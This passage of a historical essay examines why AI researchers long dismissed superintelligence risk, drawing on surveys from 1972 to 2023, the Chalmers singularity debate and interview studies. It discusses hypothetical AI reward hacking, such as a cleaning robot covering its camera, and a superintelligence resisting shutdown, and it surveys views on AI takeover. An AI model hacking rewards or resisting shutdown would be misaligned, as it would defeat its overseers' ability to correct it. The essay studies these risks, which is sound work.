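Powell's charge is stronger against Michie, whose funding really was in danger. McCarthy explains in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that Britain's Science Research Council had asked James Lighthill for his survey to help it decide requests for AI funding. Lighthill dated the survey July 1972, a month after the meeting in Italy, and began by noting that such requests were increasing. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), he thought that work on intelligent robots, Michie's speciality, had achieved little, and he doubted that AI was a valid "integrated field of research". Michie replied with an impassioned defence of the work at Edinburgh and argued for more funding.

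Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, treats the affair as a dispute over how research relates to practical applications. That dispute gave Michie a reason to talk about what AI was good for, and his plans for the conference moved in that direction. In April 1971 he planned to call it "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker", or something very close to it, and he described only threats: lost jobs, damage to people's intellectual self-image, and military dangers. By June 1972 the title was "The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research", and Green's write-up included about as many benefits as risks.

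Powell's own reading is that Lighthill's review might have caused the shift towards benefits. That's a reasonable guess, but she quotes no letter in which Michie gives that reason. The new title may instead have come from "Social implications of intelligent machines", a 1971 paper by Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had worked with Michie at Edinburgh. Michie sent the paper to the foundation to justify the conference. It's also unclear how much Michie knew about Lighthill's verdict. In February 1972 he wrote that Lighthill should either "be for us" or "get with it", which suggests he still hoped to win the argument.

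The review is also a poor explanation for why everyone else signed. Seven of the ten men worked for American or Japanese institutions, which did not depend on a British research council, though government money for basic research was getting scarcer in the United States too. Michie had the most to fear from Lighthill, yet he was the one who spent the next few years trying to restart the discussion. If fear of losing funding had been the main reason researchers avoided the subject, he should have been the first to drop it.

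### Krueger's colleagues in Montreal

Forty years later, in 2013, David Krueger began a master's degree at the University of Montreal, then a leading centre for deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. He was already worried about human extinction. In *Diary of a Doomer* he recalls expecting that the experts either had good reasons not to worry, were looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or "hadn't really thought about it". Most hadn't thought about it, though a few welcomed the replacement. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, Krueger said that it would "eat the earth". Everyone looked at him as if he were crazy, and they seemed surprised that he had an opinion.

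The subject became harder to avoid once Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was in the news. Yoshua Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, said that people read too much science fiction. He played down the worries on Canadian radio and sent the interview to the research group's mailing list. Krueger wrote back that he agreed more with the alarmists, and 66 replies followed, including 21 of his own and 11 from Bengio. Krueger remembers Bengio arguing in person that whales have bigger brains than people but aren't superintelligent. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, have since given their own accounts of why they did not worry sooner. Krueger says that at first almost everyone he raised the subject with mocked him or called him crazy or a fearmonger. He believes researchers engaged with Bostrom's book only because they felt they had to defend themselves in public.

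A student who watched this happen to a labmate would have learned to keep quiet, so the damage to reputation was real. But Krueger's main finding, that many researchers had never thought about the risk, weakens the strong version of the incentive argument, because they could not have been suppressing concerns they didn't have. In *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 comment article for *New Scientist*, he called the main reasons for dismissal "cultural and historical". He wrote that after several waves of hype had come to nothing, most researchers stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and settled for narrower tasks such as autonomous driving.

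This still leaves room for a weaker claim, that incentives may have affected which questions researchers asked in the first place. In 2010, working out what a superintelligence would want rarely led to a paper or a grant, so few people spent even an afternoon on it. I doubt letters or interviews could easily settle this, because a researcher who never considered a question can't explain why.

There is more direct evidence that some researchers worried about funding. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) reports that after a paper on deliberately malevolent AI, some senior researchers raised concerns with its authors about how such a publication might affect the field's development and funding. He doesn't name them or say how many there were. Their concern reveals little about what they thought of the risk, because a researcher who considered the paper nonsense would have had just as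 much reason to worry that funders might believe it.

Yampolskiy also suggests self-image as a motive, quoting Baum's argument that superintelligence threatens people's sense of self-worth because they may not feel useful once computers have surpassed them. This explanation fits AI researchers poorly, since they chose careers building machines that do what people do, and some of them hoped those machines would outperform people. If self-image played a part, it was more likely through their belief that their work was good for the world.

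### Silence and what it hides

Pluralistic ignorance would explain how a field could neglect a risk that many of its members took seriously. Suppose that 40 of 100 researchers privately think superintelligence deserves study. Three of them talk about it openly whatever others think. The other 37 would do so only if they believed at least 25 colleagues agreed, which they judge by what they hear. They hear only three people, so they stay silent, and the number speaking stays at three. If somebody published the true figure, all 37 could speak up the next day without having changed their minds about AI.

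From outside, this group looks the same as one in which only three people are worried. To tell the two groups apart, someone has to ask researchers both what they think and what they believe their colleagues think.

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They had noticed that a young researcher may avoid an important topic because the community seems not to value it. In May and June 2022 they asked people to agree or disagree with statements and then guess what share of their peers would agree, choosing from bands 20 percentage points wide. The results cover 327 people who had recently published at least two papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of those who qualified. Average guesses are calculated from the midpoint of each band.

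| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
| Artificial general intelligence, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Automation could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
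| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| NLP researchers should draw more on neighbouring disciplines | 82% | 53% |

Respondents' average guess about their colleagues' views on catastrophe was almost exactly right. The method could detect errors, since the last two rows show that respondents overestimated support for scaling by 30 points and underestimated support for interdisciplinary work by 29. They also underestimated how many colleagues expected AI to transform society. So there was some pluralistic ignorance about how powerful AI might become, but apparently not about whether it might be catastrophic.

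However, if the worried third guessed low and everyone else guessed high, the errors would cancel out in the average, and the worried people's guesses are the ones that matter for pluralistic ignorance. The catastrophe question also drew many complaints. Some respondents thought nuclear war was too high a bar and would have agreed to something milder, which suggests that 36% understates the concern. Others objected to the idea that AI makes decisions at all.

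The survey's date matters more than either problem. By 2022 researchers had been arguing about Bostrom's book for eight years, so a false impression that was common in 2009 could have faded. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 77% of the experts it surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The 2022 survey is good evidence that worried NLP researchers were not a hidden majority that year, but it doesn't rule out a hidden minority in 2009.

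In the same survey, 32% of respondents who expected NLP to be good for the world in future thought an AI catastrophe plausible, compared with 60% of those who did not expect it to be good. Motivated reasoning could explain the gap, if people who were proud of their field avoided the thought that it could end in disaster. But honest reasoning could also explain it, because anyone who thinks a catastrophe plausible has a reason to expect less good from the field. And because 87% of respondents expected the field to do good, even 32% of that group was many people who thought a catastrophe plausible.

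### Incentives on the other side

Sceptics can make the same argument about people who warn of the risk, since alarm also brings money, fame and influence. The insults that Yampolskiy collected from sceptics include "opportunism" and "hype". As early as 1972, a foundation interested in the dangers of AI paid for a five-day meeting by an Italian lake. In the Montreal email thread, Krueger was already defending the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with existential risk, against the idea that Elon Musk's $10 million alone explained its priorities.

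Krueger now has a stake of his own. He is a public advocate with a nonprofit called Evitable, according to the podcast For Humanity, and his memories of how badly his colleagues argued support his cause. The suspicion is blunt in the title of Mattila's interview with him, *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president who served on its 2009 panel, sees a slant in the research as well. He declined to take part in a large survey of AI researchers because he thought many of its questions came from the "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

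This objection is a good one against people who dismiss today's sceptics by pointing to their salaries. It is much weaker for the period before 2014, because the rewards for raising the alarm mostly came after the neglect that needs explaining. An AI researcher who raised it before then could expect very little in return, as Michie found when he couldn't get ten people to come to a Greek island.

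A more basic objection is that a motive does not show a belief to be false. Researchers with every reason to dismiss superintelligence might still have been right to dismiss it. What a motive can do is make their opinion less informative. Let $R$ mean that the risk is real and $D$ that a given researcher dismisses it. Bayes' rule gives the odds after hearing the dismissal:

$$\frac{P(R \mid D)}{P(\text{not } R \mid D)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not } R)} \times \frac{P(D \mid R)}{P(D \mid \text{not } R)}$$

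Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that the risk is real. A researcher with nothing at stake might dismiss it 30% of the time if it were real and 90% if it were not, so their dismissal should lower your estimate to about 3.6%. A researcher whose grant depends on the answer might dismiss it 90% of the time if it were real and 95% if it were not, so their dismissal should lower your estimate only to about 9.5%. You would learn almost nothing from it and would have to look at the arguments yourself. The same is true of a warning from a campaigner who would have given it either way.

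## The case that the arguments came in the wrong form

Around 2010, an AI researcher who wanted to judge the arguments directly would have had to read blog posts, popular books and talks from enthusiasts' conferences. These contained thought experiments, without theorems to check or experiments to repeat. Many of the advocates had never published in the field, and some also expected a "singularity" in which people would upload their minds to computers. A fair-minded researcher could have put all this aside without considering whether a superintelligence would resist shutdown.

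If form was the obstacle, researchers should have been more receptive to the same arguments once respected people presented them in a familiar style. Several people tried this from 2010 onwards.

The form of the arguments can't explain why researchers set them aside in the early decades, though. Wiener wrote in *Science*, Good wrote in *Advances in Computers*, and both had strong credentials. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out in *The Singularity* (2010) that Good was "an eminent academic", yet few people appreciated his article at the time. This explanation best fits the two decades after 1993, when the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought the word "singularity" into wider use.

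The word itself caused confusion. Some people use it for any technological change too fast to predict, and others for Good's intelligence explosion. In its strictest sense, it means that speed and intelligence become infinite. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later the best-known writer at the Singularity Institute, gave a short argument for the strict version in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and that machines take over the work. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

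$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

After four years the machines would be infinitely fast, which Chalmers acknowledged is physically impossible. Good's idea does not require infinite speed, because a chain of improvements could stop at a finite level and still leave people far behind. But a researcher who had encountered only the infinite version could easily think that refuting it refuted Good's as well. Yudkowsky's 1996 article also predicted a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later stopped endorsing.

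### Chalmers puts the argument in premises

Chalmers, who is best known for his work on consciousness, thought that the idea's "highly speculative flavour" was perhaps what had put academics off. He wrote his paper for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* after speaking at the 2009 Singularity Summit, and he set the argument out in premises so that critics would have to say which one they denied:

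1. There will be human-level AI within centuries.
2. If there is, AI more intelligent than any person will follow within decades.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any person, superintelligence will follow within decades.

Chalmers defined superintelligence as a system as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Each premise makes an exception for "defeaters", such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. He supported the first premise mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate. He supported the second by arguing that people can usually extend the methods that produce a new technology. The third depends on his "proportionality thesis", that more intelligent systems are correspondingly better at designing intelligent systems.

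The journal printed 26 commentaries, including nine by academic philosophers and eight by AI researchers. In his 2012 reply, also called *The Singularity*, Chalmers counted about fifteen that supported the idea or were sympathetic to it, three that were mildly sceptical and about seven that rejected it. The mild sceptics all engaged with his premises at least a little. Three of the seven firm sceptics engaged with them in detail, but the other four did not really engage with them. Chalmers called this a partial success.

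Robin Hanson, an economist and one of the mild sceptics, objected that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting. Average IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade, and human societies have become vastly more capable. Hanson argued that if those trends continue, there will be superintelligence in the future, and no special argument about machines is needed to show it. The conflicts Chalmers feared would then be ordinary conflicts between generations, which societies could handle with enforceable contracts for retirement and inheritance. Chalmers replied that three points a decade gives only 90 points in 300 years, far short of the gap between a person and a mouse.

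The philosopher Jesse Prinz had a stranger objection. He argued that if superintelligence is likely, then superintelligent beings have probably already run many simulations of people like us, and we are probably in one. Our simulators would probably destroy us before we became a threat to them, so we would never reach superintelligence. Chalmers answered that most simulations probably run unobserved and pose little danger to their makers. Prinz's objection was itself highly speculative, so a dislike of speculation probably wasn't his reason for rejecting the argument.

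The most useful objection came from Drew McDermott, the AI researcher who had warned of an "AI Winter" in 1984. He pointed out that improvements can continue forever without passing a fixed limit, if each is much smaller than the last. Chalmers had ruled this out by definition, since he required every step to be at least some fixed size $\delta$, so that $n$ steps add up to at least $n\delta$. But this leaves open whether machines will keep improving by at least that much. Twelve years after McDermott's objection, Thorstad (2024) was still pressing the point in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing that the hypothesis depends on assumptions about growth that its defenders have not supported well enough.

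McDermott and the philosopher Daniel Dennett also thought people should talk about other things, such as environmental catastrophe or our dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it, which would leave thousands of people to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment.

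There is little sign that AI researchers in general noticed any of this. Eight of them wrote commentaries, but several, such as Ray Kurzweil and Ben Goertzel, were already prominent in discussions of the singularity, and none had served on AAAI's 2009 panel. Chalmers had published in a journal about consciousness, where AI researchers would probably not look for news about their field. He had improved the argument's form but had not reached the people who had ignored it. He had also concentrated on whether superintelligence would arrive, and only three of the commentaries dealt mainly with how to make its arrival go well.

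### A sympathetic reader finds the arguments vague

The Singularity Institute, a small American charity, was the main organisation promoting the risk arguments in these years. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained on LessWrong why he would not recommend it to donors. He was a good test reader because he thought reducing extinction risk was a promising cause, had read a very large share of the institute's public arguments, and had no AI career to protect.

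One of Karnofsky's three main objections was to the institute's plan to develop a theory for giving a superintelligence "Friendly" goals, meaning goals in harmony with what humans want. He thought switching on such a machine would have a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the design. His reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

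Karnofsky also thought the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps compares routes and displays the best one, but it does nothing to make the driver take it. He expected people could build very intelligent software the same way, and complained that Omohundro's paper on AI drives had ruled this out by defining AI as a system with goals.

Finally, he thought the institute's scenario required a sudden jump to general intelligence. If ordinary AI transformed the world first, a theory of Friendliness from 2012 would probably be useless by the time anyone needed it.

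His other complaints were about the form of the arguments and the institute's standing. He found the arguments too vague to refute because he couldn't tell which reply the institute would defend. The institute had few impressive endorsements and published little research for the size of its staff, who put much of their effort into LessWrong posts and "rationality training". To him, it often seemed to blame other people's disbelief on their inferior rationality, which is a poor way to find flaws in an argument. The institute had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

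Luke Muehlhauser, who had recently become the institute's executive director, read a draft and largely agreed, telling Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct or "not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". In a longer reply, he admitted that the institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements. But he defended its popular writing, which included a Harry Potter story about rationality, as a way of attracting the money and mathematicians that serious research would need.

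The institute did not concede the point about tools. Yudkowsky argued that a system that only recommends plans has hidden dangers, and that making it safe takes the same expertise. Muehlhauser added that companies would have strong economic reasons to turn tools into agents. Yudkowsky also thought it unfair to expect a ready answer, since each critic found a different solution obvious, and John McCarthy, for example, had not found tools the obvious one. He was wrong about McCarthy, whose 1972 letter to Michie recommended something very similar, a machine that tells people how to reach their own goals.

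So the complaints about form were more than snobbery. A reader who wanted the institute to be right had studied its arguments for years without finding an answer to a natural objection, one that a founder of AI had in effect raised forty years earlier.

Karnofsky later changed his mind about the risk, and his reasons weaken his own complaint about endorsements. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he had originally guessed that the experts had strong reasons for their lack of concern and weren't bothering to explain them. After getting to know AI researchers better and seeing how they received Bostrom's book, he concluded that no field had the relevant expertise. On that view, the institute could not have provided the expert support he had asked it for in 2012.

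### Engineers and philosophers

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher who entered the field in 2011, described the clash of styles in *More Is Different for AI* (2022). People who take what he calls the Engineering approach start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious, or for small ones that they expect to get worse. People who take the Philosophy approach start from the most advanced systems imaginable and use thought experiments to work out how those would behave. Omohundro's chess robot is an example of the Philosophy approach, since nobody had built a robot that understood what being switched off meant.

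Engineers tend to find Philosophy confused and ungrounded, while philosophers tend to think most Engineering work has little to do with long-term safety. Steinhardt started out mostly as an engineer, though he had more sympathy for Philosophy than the median machine-learning researcher, whose sympathy he put at about 0%.

Steinhardt came to think that Engineering, taken seriously, supports thought experiments. Engineers know from experience that machine-learning systems change qualitatively as they grow, so future systems will probably fail in ways that no present system does, and researchers who study only present systems will miss those failures. In a discussion of *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, another post in the series, a reader objected that all the evidence for such changes had come from engineers. Steinhardt thought that both approaches have strengths, and that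 engineers underrate Philosophy about as badly as people who favor Philosophy underrate data.

*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, a small pilot study from 2022, tested whether researchers react to style. Twenty-eight researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences read or watched eight introductions to AI safety. They rated how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. Steinhardt's essays ranked highest, and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI ranked lowest. In their comments, participants asked for empirical evidence and for authors who did AI research, and they complained about philosophy and speculation.

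That fits the explanation, but the texts also differed in content. One reader of the study pointed out that the two most direct about existential risk, Carlsmith's talk and an essay by Ajeya Cotra, ranked lowest. Participants may have preferred the engineers' texts because those made milder claims. To separate style from content, a researcher would have to write the same claim in both styles and give each version to different people. The study also showed everyone the texts in the same order, with the authors' names on them.

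### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

The most important attempt to translate the worry into machine-learning terms was "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016). Its six authors included Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, and they worked at places such as Google, OpenAI and Stanford. They asked how a machine-learning system might do harm by accident, and illustrated five problems with a cleaning robot:

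- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking.** It earns its reward for seeing no mess by covering its camera.
- **Scalable oversight.** It has to learn from occasional feedback, because nobody has time to check everything it does.
- **Safe exploration.** It tries out new ways of mopping, and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift.** It learned to clean offices and now works in a factory, where its habits are dangerous.

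Some of this was familiar from Wiener's bottle factory and McCarthy's machine with a reward button. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" added a set of problems that a graduate student could start work on the next day, with existing methods and a good chance of a publishable result. It deliberately left out superintelligence, arguing that people could discuss accidents more precisely without extreme scenarios.

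Researchers soon began working on these problems. In 2017 a team at the AI company DeepMind built small grid worlds in which a learning program could fail in several of these ways. The same year, Amodei and Paul Christiano, another of the six authors, helped develop a method for training a system on people's comparisons of its behaviour. Companies later used versions of this method to train chatbots. The authors were already interested in such work, so some of it would probably have happened without the paper.

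A researcher could accept every word of the paper and still think superintelligence was nonsense. This made the paper easy to agree with, but it also makes the growth of safety research after 2016 weak evidence that researchers had accepted the original argument. The translation did not spread very far either. "Scalable oversight" is the paper's own term, and only 23% of the AI experts Severin Field surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) knew it well or fairly well. The figure was 21% for "instrumental convergence", which comes from the philosophers.

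### What Field's respondents knew

Field emailed his survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He got 111 responses, or about 10%. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. He asked how well they knew eight terms, four from AI safety and four from machine learning.

| Term | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
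|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Different goals lead to the same means | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI should do what a wiser humanity would want | 77% |
| Machine learning algorithms | Programs that learn from data | 0% |
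| Logistic regression | A simple model for yes-or-no outcomes | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the data | 43% |
| Markov random fields | A way to map which variables depend on each other | 41% |

The survey's results show that 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The abstract, which people often quote, wrongly gives this as the share who had even heard of it. More than 40% of the experts also knew little or nothing about two standard ideas in their own field, machine learning, so unfamiliarity with a safety term may partly reflect how narrowly researchers specialise.

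Respondents who knew the safety terms worried more. Of those who knew scalable oversight well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that people overstate catastrophic risks (correlation −0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism may therefore come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with its premises.

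The evidence for that is thin. A correlation of −0.23 accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Only about 25 respondents knew scalable oversight well, so 15% of them is about four people. About ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported Field's work. They would know the terms and worry about the risk whether or not one causes the other. People who were already worried also probably read about the subject because of it.

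One result does support Field's suggestion. Most respondents knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, which is close to the same idea in plain words. The jargon may have kept some researchers from recognizing an idea they found plausible.

Field also ran an experiment in which he randomly gave each respondent one of four short readings and asked for their opinions before and after. Three were warnings: Stuart Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", Bill Joy's *Wired* essay, and a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a *Wired* news story about AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Respondents found Russell's text the most convincing. After the readings, opinion moved slightly towards concern,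 but no text made a statistically significant difference.

This study was a fair test of whether five minutes with a better-written warning transforms an expert's opinion, and it found that it doesn't. It could easily have missed a smaller effect, because only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, a simple comparison of answers on the five-point scale would reliably detect only differences of about a point or more, although asking everyone twice makes the test somewhat more sensitive.

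### Conversations with 97 researchers

Longer conversations seem to have done more. Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022 and put the main risk arguments to them one at a time. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. The researchers split fairly evenly on whether highly intelligent systems would have a dangerous incentive to avoid being shut off. The most common objections were that designers would not give a system an objective that created this incentive, and that people or other AI systems would be monitoring it.

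Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. In a conversation, people can raise their own objections and get answers, which they can't do with a paper or a five-minute excerpt. But Gates had no comparison group, and people may exaggerate an interview's effect when the interviewer's team asks about it. Gates also wrote on LessWrong that the response rate was very low, which made the sample friendlier than the field.

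Of the 55 researchers who answered a question about working on alignment themselves, 13 were potentially interested. Nearly all of them said they would need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or an incentive. Some of the others wanted to see examples of the danger in current systems first.

### Was style an excuse?

Critics of AI researchers can reply that complaints about style were only an excuse. Their best example is Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. If researchers had dismissed the warnings because they came from outsiders, Russell's should have persuaded them. Yet when he began to warn about superintelligence in 2014, other prominent researchers, such as Oren Etzioni, continued to dispute the danger.

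A commenter on *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* made a related accusation, that people call an idea deep when someone they respect says it and "speculative" when a nobody does. The study's ratings don't fit this very well. Russell had the highest standing of the eight authors, but his essay ranked only fifth. A talk by Gates, who is not an AI researcher, ranked second, though it reported what AI researchers think.

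Russell's reception weakens this explanation less than it seems to. Better form should get an argument a hearing, but it can't guarantee agreement, and Russell did get a hearing. Researchers argued with him in public, whereas they had mostly passed over the Singularity Institute. But his reputation gave him no new evidence, and like Omohundro, he was reasoning about machines that nobody had built. The researchers in Gates's interviews and the pilot study asked for examples from current systems, which neither a famous author nor a better style could have supplied in 2014. That request is hard to call an excuse, and it has more to do with the case for filtering than with form.

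## What researchers believed, 1972 to 2026

The filtering defence works best if AI researchers thought the risk was negligible, while the strong version of the incentives explanation requires that many of them thought it was real and kept quiet. Surveys can help settle which is right for the years in which they were conducted.

### Michie's poll

Donald Michie was decades ahead of everyone else here. In 1972 he put his questions from Villa Serbelloni to 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence, and he published the answers in *Nature* the following February. One question concerned the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who replied to it called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming", according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*. (AI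 Impacts is a research project on the consequences of human-level AI.)

Michie wrote almost nothing about his method. He didn't report how many people skipped the takeover question. If unworried people skipped it more often, the even split is misleading. He also didn't define "takeover", and "substantial" might mean a 5% chance to one person and 50% to another.

The same scientists did not expect such machines soon. Asked when computers would show intelligence at adult human level, one chose ten years, 17 chose twenty, 19 chose fifty and 25 chose more than fifty. Müller and Bostrom print these figures as percentages in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), but they add up to 62, so they are almost certainly numbers of people. Most respondents also thought that success would enhance human intellectual and cultural life. Some of them probably believed both that a takeover was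 a real but distant risk and that the work was worth doing.

### The surveys of 2012 to 2023

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked again forty years later. They told respondents to assume "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, and defined it as a machine that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average, they gave "extremely bad" 18%.

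That 18% average depends heavily on whom Müller and Bostrom invited, and most of their 170 respondents were not ordinary AI researchers. Seventy-two had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, and they averaged 24%. Another 43 came from a conference on the philosophy of AI and averaged 18%. The respondents most like ordinary AI researchers were 26 members of the Greek AI society, who averaged 6%, and 29 of the hundred most-cited authors in the field, who averaged 8%.

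Later surveys fixed this by writing to everyone who had published at the main machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, run for AI Impacts in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of a similar group. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022 and, on a much larger scale, in 2023 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). All these surveys kept the five outcomes but changed the example given for the last outcome to human extinction.

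| Year | People invited | Replies | Chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Two specialist conferences, the Greek AI society, the 100 most-cited authors | 170 of 549 (31%) | Mean 18% |
| 2016 | Authors at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | Median 5% |
| 2019 | Authors at the same two conferences | 524 of 2,652 (20%) | Median 2% |
| 2022 | Half the authors at the same two conferences | 738 (about 17%) | Median 5%, mean 14% |
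| 2023 | Authors at six leading venues | 2,778 of 18,459 (15%) | Median 5%, mean 9% |

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. In 2023 the mean was higher than the median because one respondent in ten gave a probability of 25% or more. About 42% of respondents gave less than 5%.

Researchers probably did not become less worried in 2019, despite the dip to 2%. Most of Zhang's respondents considered a milder milestone, machines that can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. AI Impacts had asked about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Only 373 people answered Zhang's question about outcomes, and their overall optimism did not differ significantly from that of respondents in 2016.

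AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, but its methods *FAQ* still lists the results as "coming soon". Oren Etzioni, who disputed Stuart Russell's warnings, ran his own poll in 2016 and concluded that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat.

### The dispute over wording

Thomas Dietterich, who turned down his invitation to the 2023 survey, thought its questions were slanted. He also objected that some of them told respondents to assume machines would one day outperform people at everything, which not every researcher believes. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming headline. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey asked respondents to speculate about extinction without specifying a mechanism.

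The complaint about the assumption matters because answers to such questions are conditional on it. If a researcher gives human-level machines a 20% chance of ever existing, and an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance if they do, that researcher puts the overall risk at 1%, but the headline figure would be 5%.

However, AI Impacts also asked about extinction without that assumption. In 2023 each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

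- When the cause was future AI advances, the median was 5%.
- When the cause was human inability to control future advanced AI, the median was 10%.
- When the cause was future AI advances and the period was the next 100 years, the median was 5%.

So the assumption does not explain the 5%. However, people asked about extinction from inability to control AI gave a higher probability than people asked about extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first can't be more likely than the second, which includes it. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the fuller description of the danger seems to have made it sound more likely.

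Other answers were even less reliable. The 2023 respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047, and a 50% chance that they could do every *occupation* by 2116. It is hard to see how those dates could be 69 years apart. Grace and her colleagues also cite an experiment by other researchers in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Those who first saw examples of rare events, such as the chance of dying by lightning, gave estimates almost a million times lower.

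Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, reasonably argues that 5% is not just a careless way of writing "practically zero". Someone who meant one in a million but felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1. She also points out that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than the rest. If people came to see the figure as silly after thinking about it, those respondents should have given lower numbers.

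Dietterich also objects more broadly that respondents were guessing, and that someone should have paid for a careful analysis of each risk instead. Grace answers that people had often claimed nobody working in AI was worried, and she thinks that if most researchers do take the risk seriously, at least one survey should establish it. They are arguing about different uses of the numbers. Dietterich is right that thousands of quick guesses are a poor estimate of the danger, but they can still show what respondents believe, which is what matters for explaining the field's silence. The safest reading of the 5% is that a typical researcher thought the chance was small but not zero.

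### Who answered

Most people invited to take each of these surveys did not reply, and those who did might have been unusually worried. Hubert Dreyfus, whose early criticism of AI had turned out mostly right, told Müller and Bostrom that their questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents to answer and got three replies, too few to show whether worry had affected who replied.

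Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, ignored the AI Impacts invitation because she generally ignores strangers who email her asking for work. She guessed that such surveys attract more junior people. The 2016 data bear her out: respondents averaged about 2,700 citations and 8.6 years in the field, against 4,500 citations and 11.1 years for a sample of those who hadn't replied. It is less clear that this matters. The most senior group anyone has asked, Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors, gave an average of 8%, close to the 9% of the much larger and more junior group in 2023. (There were only 29 of them, and the definitions differed.)

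AI Impacts did more than most to avoid attracting respondents who were already worried about AI. Its 2023 invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk, and respondents could earn $50. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. About a third of respondents had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. This is the best check for bias, because these people are unlikely to have taken part to express alarm.

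A bias could survive all that, so it helps to work out how much damage one could do. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Suppose that people with that opinion were twice as likely to reply as everyone else. Their true share among all the researchers invited would then be

$$\frac{58/2}{58/2 + 42} = \frac{29}{71} \approx 41\%.$$

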